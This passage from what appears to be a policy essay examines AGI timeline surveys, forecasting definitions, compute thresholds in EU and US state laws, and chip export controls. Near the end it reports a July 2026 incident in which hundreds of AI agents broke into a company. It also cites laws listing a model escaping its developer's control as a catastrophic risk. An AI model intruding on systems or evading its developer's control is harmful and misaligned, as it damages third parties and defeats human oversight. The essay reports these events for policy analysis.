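Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. One possible reason is the format of the questions. Half the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. The other half were given years and asked for the probabilities, which produced much later forecasts. A 50% chance of a machine that could do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second, although both groups were asked about the same machine.

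The effect of question format is a good reason not to take any single date too seriously, but it does not explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because both questions were asked in both formats. Adamczewski (2024) lists the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of success gave a median answer of 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Those asked for the chance of success within 20 years gave a median answer of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

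The questions that came just before are a more promising explanation. Researchers who got the occupation question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to go and dated that too. Someone who has just decided that machines will need 80 years to replace, say, a diplomat can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The task question came without this exercise, so people may have pictured fairly ordinary tasks when they read "every task". AI Impacts could test this by leaving the questions about particular jobs out of half the questionnaires. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but that could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents were very pessimistic about the century.

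In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues attribute the different dates to deployment, since full automation requires AI to be in economic use as well as capable. This explanation conflicts with the survey question, which excluded adoption. Some researchers may have considered adoption anyway, because it is hard to imagine every job being automated without imagining employers automating them.

The researchers may also have imagined a job as a whole human role, with the experience and trust that come with it. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. The system would not yet know the company's culture or have lived through a business cycle. Ord thought it might take between six months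 and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. He was not discussing the surveys, but if the researchers reasoned like this, they were right to give a later date for occupations. Even so, Ord's upper figure is less than a third of the gap.

No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. I lean towards the preceding questions as the cause, but whatever the cause, many researchers evidently did not treat "every task" and "every occupation" as descriptions of the same machine.

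### A date between two camps

The 2116 date is also less of a consensus than it looks. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski found that estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 fell into two large clusters, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%. If half a group is sure something will happen by 2100 and the other half is sure it will not, the average is 50%, which nobody in the group believes. The averaged curve does not reach an 80% chance of full automation until 2843.

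Adamczewski combines the two questions and uses the median person's probability for each year instead of the average. His analysis gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Treating two conflicting answers as equally good is debatable, but choosing only one of them is worse. He found that people report the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. AI Impacts did this too, and its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) admits that the headline figure "biasedly" leaves out the occupation question.

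Another result from the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. But each researcher answered about a single area, such as computer vision, and doing well in each area separately would not produce a machine that can do a job.

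AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. Even this survey came before most of the progress on ARC-AGI and on METR's tasks.

### How much the machine has to be able to do

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that company definitions of AGI differ on how many tasks the machine must master. Microsoft's refers to all tasks, Google's to most cognitive tasks and OpenAI's to most economically valuable work. The definitions also leave open which human the machine must match, which could be the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

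Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has to settle such points in advance so that it can later decide whether an event has happened. It has two questions on AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles that depend on common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game from limited practice. For the "first general AI system", it must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it, answer questions in 57 subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car with robot hands.

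On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. Both groups used the same website, so most of the four-year difference probably reflects the criteria. Leading models already scored in the high 80s on the 57-subject test in 2024, close to the required average of 90%, so much of the delay presumably comes from the robot and harder conversation requirements.

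A longer list of required abilities makes the date later for a simple reason, which is that the date belongs to whichever ability arrives last. Suppose there are ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by a given year. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the abilities arrive together, as they tend to in a growing child, the chance of having all of them is still 90%. A forecaster who expected AI to develop like a person would give nearly the same date for a short list of required abilities as for a long one. Metaculus users do not, so they seem to expect AI's abilities to develop at least somewhat unevenly.

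The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, and must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from the AI experts on the institute's panel and 2047 from the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

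Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. Combining the two medians, which is only a rough calculation, gives this chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the panel's 2050 is really a 40% date, and the 50% date would be later.

| Forecast | What the machine must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass four tests | August 2028 |
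| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass four harder tests, one of them with a robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Beat workers at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Beat workers in every occupation | 2116 |

Broader requirements largely account for the later dates in the table. Passing four tests is a much narrower requirement than doing all office work, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting sites give earlier dates than surveys because the sites need narrow, checkable criteria. But the rows also differ in who answered and when. The institute's panel leaves out physical work, and its experts had seen about two and a half more years of rapid progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023. They still gave a later date than those researchers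 had given for every task, including physical ones. The higher standard of comparison may explain this, or the panel may be more cautious.

Only about four years of the spread, the difference between the two Metaculus questions, can be attributed to the requirements with much confidence. The 18-year gap between the stronger Metaculus system and the institute's AGI combines the effect of the definition with the effect of who was asked. Separating the two effects would require asking the same panel about both definitions.

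Even specialists sometimes confuse the definitions used in different surveys. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it describes a much less capable machine than the 2023 definition, under which AI must do every task better and more cheaply than people can.

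### Three-quarters who doubt scaling

In a survey published in March 2025, a panel on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 AI researchers, most of them academics, directly about the strong scaling view. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Most (77%) would also rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

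The 76% comes from a question about whether one method will work, with no date attached. Salvaggio takes the figure as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, as his title says, and it has since become popular in policy debates. But someone who expects this method to fail may expect another to work soon. LeCun would presumably be among the 76%, yet in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer. Sutskever also thinks something important is missing, and he estimated 5 to 20 years. Both could be more optimistic than the AI Impacts respondents. A researcher could also believe that scaling will succeed and still expect the necessary computing power to take until 2060.

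What counts as "current AI approaches" has also changed since the survey. Some of the 475 respondents may have meant pretraining alone, which left ARC-AGI largely unsolved. Others may have included the reasoning models that solved it. The finding is decent evidence that most researchers in the survey rejected the strong scaling view as they understood it, which counts against presenting that view as settled. It doesn't show that they expected AI to stay weak.

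Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This finding concerns different experts and a different question, so it cannot show that the AAAI's respondents were wrong about scaling. A model could beat every benchmark forecast and still lack something a person has. But if experts underestimate next year's benchmark scores, their dates for AGI also deserve less trust and are more likely to be too late than too early.

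Past predictions give little reason to defer to experts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. The 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years fits that pattern, but the same survey series gave 45 years in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so its respondents have not just been repeating the usual interval.

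### Three groups of forecasters

Averaging all these dates would combine answers to different questions. Sarma and colleagues instead sort forecasters by what they believe about the technology.

Scaling maximalists think current methods, with small improvements, will reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The review names Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and *AI 2027* as examples. Paradigm shift advocates, including LeCun and Marcus, think deep learning needs substantial new ideas. The more hopeful among them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology, but they expect regulation, reorganisation and public resistance to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

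The grouping helps separate disagreements about the machines from disagreements about how quickly companies can use them. An economic skeptic who says 2045 and a scaling maximalist who says 2030 may agree about the machines and differ only about how quickly companies can use them. A scaling maximalist and a paradigm shift advocate disagree about the machines. The review suggests testing who is right by checking whether the next, much larger training runs produce models that can handle truly unfamiliar problems.

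The groups do not reflect whether people expect the resulting AI to resemble a person. Two maximalists could give the same date even if one expects a human-like mind and the other an alien system, but they would probably disagree about which jobs AI will take over first.

### Whether there is anything to date

Some researchers object that AGI is not a threshold, so asking when it will arrive is a mistake. If AI remains expert at programming and poor at simple physical reasoning, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine its abilities into one. A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues describe, shows the difficulty. It divides human cognition into ten areas, tests models on each and combines the results into one AGI score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still had severe deficits in long-term memory, and its score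 doesn't indicate whether fixing them would take two years or twenty.

Sarma and colleagues reply that the objection is overstated. If AGI means performing every task at the level of a human expert, the definition makes sense however uneven AI's abilities are, because AI either meets that standard on every task or does not. They concede that progress toward AGI is hard to judge, since a system ahead of people in 80% of areas could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. They advise stating exactly what a forecast predicts and tracking several abilities separately.

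The reply saves the concept but makes its date less useful. If a definition includes every ability, its date depends on the one that takes longest to develop, and the most disruptive or dangerous abilities could arrive long before then. A government that planned around 2116, or even 2047, would be preparing for the loss of the last human advantage, when it might need to know which advantages will disappear first.

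## Policies that control computing power

Governments have had to act while forecasters still disagree by decades, and some have chosen to regulate computing power because they can measure it. The European Union and three American states place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. These thresholds rely on a rough link between computing power and danger. The United States also restricts the chips that China can buy. The restrictions have had several justifications, the most ambitious being that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others.

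### Where the legal lines are

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is powerful enough for this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Developers may contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission may also add a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

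In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The higher figure remains in state law. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has nearly the same wording, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence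 Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |

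California, New York and Illinois impose their strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York originally planned to identify these developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment switched to revenue, as in California, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the engrossed bill has them begin in 2028.

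### Calculating a model's compute

For pretraining, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers it knows before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Making the prediction takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as many. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

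6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times the compute of the European threshold, but little more than a third of the threshold in the American state laws. To reach 10²⁶ operations with a model of this size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens, more than the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun considers nearly all the text on the public internet.

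The formula does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model also generates its own attempts, so developers must add that computation separately. Laws that counted only pretraining would have missed much of the scaling since 2024. The state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning, and the European law counts all computation used for training.

### Whether compute tracks danger

In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that they were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She considered the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters. Less than a year later, Llama 3 8B outperformed it with 8 billion parameters. By the formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train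 and Llama about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

A later case matters more for the law because more efficient algorithms kept a capable model below the European threshold. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it reported to be better than other open models and comparable to the leading closed ones. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

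Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which suggests how quickly a fixed computing threshold becomes outdated. If that average holds for dangerous abilities, which nobody has shown, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then produce it without being covered by any of the state laws.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so models that are no longer remarkable also cross the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. A fixed threshold therefore stops singling out the most advanced models, and it also misses models trained with less computing power that have abilities once confined to the most advanced ones.

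It is therefore unclear whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch a particular danger, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading models. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the July text keeps the original figure.

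Thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a model. Increasing it can make the model more capable without adding to its training compute, as it did for o3 on ARC-AGI. A user can also run many copies at once, and a thousand coordinated agents may be dangerous even if a single assistant running the same model is harmless.

In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as an initial filter, though not as a precise measure of risk. Compute correlates with capability and is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can partly check it. No capability test has all these advantages, and most tests require a finished model. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to select models for closer examination, then testing those models to decide what precautions they need.

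Using a compute threshold to select models for further testing works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the later test can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested. The European law addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models individually. The state laws make compute part of the definition of the models they cover, so a general model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside them whatever it can do.

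According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the changes made to satisfy opponents of SB 53 included exempting models below the compute threshold and removing independent audits. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

These laws are based on an assumed link between scale and risk, not on the assumption that a large model has a human-like mind. New York's bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. One clause covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion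 or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording avoids the question of whether the model has intentions. People who expect scaling to produce powerful minds very unlike ours have as much reason to support such a law as people who expect human-like ones.

### How the race to AGI entered US policy

Chip controls also regulate scale, but earlier, by limiting how much computing power a country can buy. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of weapons development, military planning and surveillance.

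A 2023 update measures a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The main limit is 4,800, so the H200 is more than three times over it.

Belief in scaling probably influenced the 2022 decision as well. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a Brookings essay by the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy, quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. Miller thinks the "real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, which he connects to scaling laws. A person could accept this reasoning without expecting AGI soon, since restricting chips makes some strategic sense if more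 computing gives a rival better AI of any kind.

The stronger idea, that the first country to reach AGI wins lasting dominance, spread in Washington after the release of ChatGPT that November. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three beliefs popular among policymakers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to the article, Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the 2022 controls, and Open Philanthropy, which produced Cotra's brain-based forecast, funded two influential research organisations, CSET and RAND. Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer, as the article discloses. These connections show that people who took AGI seriously had access to the government, but not how much their views affected any particular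 rule.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a large technological lead let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq with few losses. He thought no private company could be trusted with such a weapon, so he expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through "The Project", modelled on the Manhattan Project. Transformer points out that he soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This gives him a financial interest in the AI race, though it does not make his argument wrong.

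In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it described as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The recommendation was not binding, but it put the idea of an AGI race, which technologists had written about in essays, into an official report to Congress.

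The Biden administration's last major step was the diffusion rule of January 2025. It divided countries into close allies with nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, a large middle group that could buy limited numbers, and countries such as China and Russia that remained barred. It also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, again using 10²⁶ operations as the threshold. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the administration was reportedly motivated in part by a wish to secure an AGI lead over China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect.

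### What the race argument needs

The race to AGI can have a winner only if people can recognise when AGI arrives. In a 2025 interview, Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein discussed the approach of AGI. Salvaggio counted several definitions of it in their conversation, from a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better, to one that can replace people in some demanding jobs. Systems meeting these definitions could arrive many years apart.

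Treating AI development as a race with a finish line would make more sense if AI developed like a person, with its abilities arriving together. A country might then have no AGI one year and a complete artificial workforce the next. If abilities arrive unevenly, one country may lead in programming while another leads in robotics, and no single date would decide the race. Uneven AI can still give a country a serious military advantage, but it would come from particular abilities, which rivals could try to copy or counter.

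The lead also has to last, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that it will not, because knowledge about AI spreads too easily. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that reasoning models could succeed. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They therefore think that a country that speeds up its own AI development may also speed up its competitor's.

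Graylin makes a similar point in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, noting that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months, even as the United States tightened its controls. This is some evidence that chip controls cannot preserve a long lead, but without them the gap might have shrunk faster or disappeared. DeepSeek's efficiency is also mixed evidence about the controls. Scarce chips may have encouraged it, but a company that gets more from each chip would also gain more from additional ones.

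Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. These technologies depend on industrial capacity and manufacturing experience, which can't be copied the way software can. Chip controls target this kind of hardware, so they may keep a rival's factories from getting the machines they need, even though they can do little to stop the rival from learning how reasoning models work.

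The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI will improve itself. If a laboratory's models make its research much faster, a head start of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish and that the leader would be slowed by physical limits such as electricity supply, to which China is adding far more than the United States. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 makes a growing lead harder to dismiss than when they wrote in May. But competitors could still copy the advances of a company that has doubled its pace, especially if its methods leak.

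The race also requires at least two competitors, and China may not be racing to build AGI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and the country's leaders have not made it a national goal. Transformer reports that AI+, the main Chinese AI plan, does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled its computing power for a single large project. The most recent Five-Year Plan says only that China will explore paths towards general AI.

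Executives at DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and a government could pursue it secretly or change its mind. But American claims about a Chinese programme have a poor record. In 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Arbel and Tokson fear that a mistaken belief in a race could start one, because each government would take the other's spending as proof that the race was real.

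### The loosening of December 2025

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but mostly changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, wanted the world to run on American technology. On this view, selling an Nvidia chip to a Chinese data centre could count as a success, since the buyer might otherwise have bought from a Chinese manufacturer.

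In December 2025, Trump announced that his administration would approve sales of the H200 to China. The chip is well above the old performance limit but far behind Nvidia's newer B300, which stays restricted. Under the conditions MacCarthy describes, exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, sellers have to check who their buyers are to prevent military use, and the government takes 25% of the sale price.

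Even at half the American volume, the quantities could matter. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 100,000 of them worked together at 40% of that speed, they would reach the American states' threshold in:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the right policy depends in large part on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. They wrote that if superintelligence is possible, the United States should tighten controls throughout the supply chain, because superintelligence would be hard to imitate quickly.

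MacCarthy accepted much of this framework in February but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a strict blockade made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and only American chips could produce it, because a short delay for China might then be decisive. But scaling seemed to him to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on selected benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. He expected future progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool, and noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding ability using only domestic chips. He therefore thought controls would deprive American firms of their largest foreign market while doing little to slow China.

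### The reception of GPT-5

Much of the talk that scaling had hit a wall stemmed from the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had raised expectations by comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Aschenbrenner had earlier made a similar comparison, with somewhat different school levels. Altman's version encouraged people to judge GPT-5 as they would judge a person with a doctorate.

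Users quickly found mistakes that no such person would make. GPT-5 miscounted the letters in "blueberry" and drew maps of the United States with invented state names. OpenAI's launch presentation included a bar chart with a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. A component meant to send each question to a suitable version of the model failed on the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many users were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, whose manner they preferred, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

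Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Two days after the launch, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. These reactions fit the views of people who already doubted that AGI was near, including the three-quarters of respondents in the AAAI survey who thought scaling was unlikely to achieve it.

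Yet the disappointment was weak evidence of a plateau. Most people compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, rather than with GPT-4. GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. If OpenAI had released nothing between the two, the jump might well have looked as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Frequent releases make progress feel slow because each model improves only a little on the last.

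GPT-5 was not a straightforward test of scaling either. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model OpenAI released in February 2025, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into training GPT-5 to reason. Unimpressive results from GPT-5 therefore could not show that more compute had stopped helping. The miscounted letters were evidence of uneven ability across tasks, which can persist while capability rises quickly.

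### Checking the plateau

The measurements available when MacCarthy wrote already counted against a general plateau, and later ones were harder still to reconcile with it.

| Measure | During 2025 | December 2025 to March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February) | No reliable figure above 16 hours |
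| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March) | 62.7% with the Standard harness (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks | No figure | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

All four measures are limited to programming, research or puzzles, where developers can give models a lot of practice or a program can often check the answer. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, and Naam found slower progress on real work. MacCarthy's claim that benchmark gains were modest is still wrong for these benchmarks, although AI had not yet transformed most jobs by early 2026.

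He was closer to the truth about pretraining, since much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This distinction matters little for export policy, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also need large numbers of chips. If anything, longer reasoning makes chips more important, since a country then needs them to run its models as well as to train them.

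Two of MacCarthy's other observations also support his case less than he suggests. He treats Claude Code as an example of progress through applications, but the tool improved largely because the models inside it became better at programming. He also cites analysts who find the leading models increasingly indistinguishable, but this compares companies at one moment and doesn't measure change over time. The models may all be improving at an increasing rate while remaining similar to each other.

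The plateau claim has failed, but this does not show that superintelligence is imminent. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or enter a long plateau. The evidence of 2026 fits a third possibility at least as well, that AI is improving quickly in some areas and slowly in others, with no agreed point at which it becomes superintelligent. In that case, policymakers need reasons for or against chip controls that do not depend on predicting when AGI will arrive.

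### Reasons that do not depend on AGI

| Reason | Does it need AGI soon? | Which policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to reach AGI dominates | Yes | The strictest controls possible |
| Military use of AI | No | Controls, though possibly narrow ones |
| Cyber capability | No | Controls, mainly to gain time |
| Market share for American chips | No | More exports |

The main argument for loosening export controls is that if American companies cannot sell chips in China, Chinese buyers will fund their competitors. This argument does not depend on scaling reaching a plateau. Graylin adds that denying China chips speeds up its search for alternatives to Nvidia. Whether exports help depends on whether each Nvidia H200 sold there replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Chinese factories cannot meet demand, most exported chips will increase China's computing power.

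The Chinese government has so far weakened the case for exports by requiring its companies to get approval before they buy the H200. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. A country that wants to make its own chips may limit imports even if the United States allows the sales, and American firms would then struggle to keep their market share.

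The official reason for the controls in 2022 was military. Armies can use AI that is well below human level, for example to recognise targets. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Graylin accepts controls for military purposes and for weapons of mass destruction but wants them narrow. He thinks armed forces gain more from deploying a usable system than from owning the most advanced one. American certification can take over a year, and he cites reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran relied on a 20-month-old model.

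His argument weakens the case that the very latest chips are needed, but narrow controls are hard to enforce. The same H200 can train a shopping assistant or a system that analyses satellite images, and an American seller can do little to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre. Broad controls avoid this problem but do serious harm to ordinary trade. They also do little about small models that run on a drone, which need far less computing power than the controls are meant to deny.

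The most pressing reason to control computing power that does not depend on AGI is cyber capability. Graylin argues that any lead in it is fleeting. Claude Mythos Preview attracted attention in the spring of 2026 for its skill at cybersecurity, and he says OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good within weeks. But a lead of a few months can be useful if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Chips also limit how many agents an attacker can run at once with a model it already has. The agent intrusions of July 2026 showed that a large number of AI agents can do harm before anyone has built AGI.

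## The July 2026 agent intrusion and what regulators were expecting

Compute thresholds apply to a model whether or not it has anything like a mind. But people who argue about such laws usually have some view of what AI is, which can influence the rules they want. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the incident tested several of these views.

### Agent, tool or library

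Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how metaphors for AI can influence regulation in her Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence. If governments see AI as a tool, they might regulate its uses as they regulate new medical devices or car designs. If they see it as an agent that may go rogue and seek power as a person might, they will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on training compute or a requirement to prove that a system will not deceive people. Other scholars compare LLMs to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what others know.

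Mitchell's clearest example comes from copyright. Satya Nadella defended training on copyrighted books by asking whether he would be infringing copyright if he read textbooks and created new knowledge. She replies that nobody could make this argument for a model they regarded as a library.

Safety laws are less closely tied to a particular metaphor for AI, since a person can support a compute threshold while thinking of AI as a dangerous machine with no motives.

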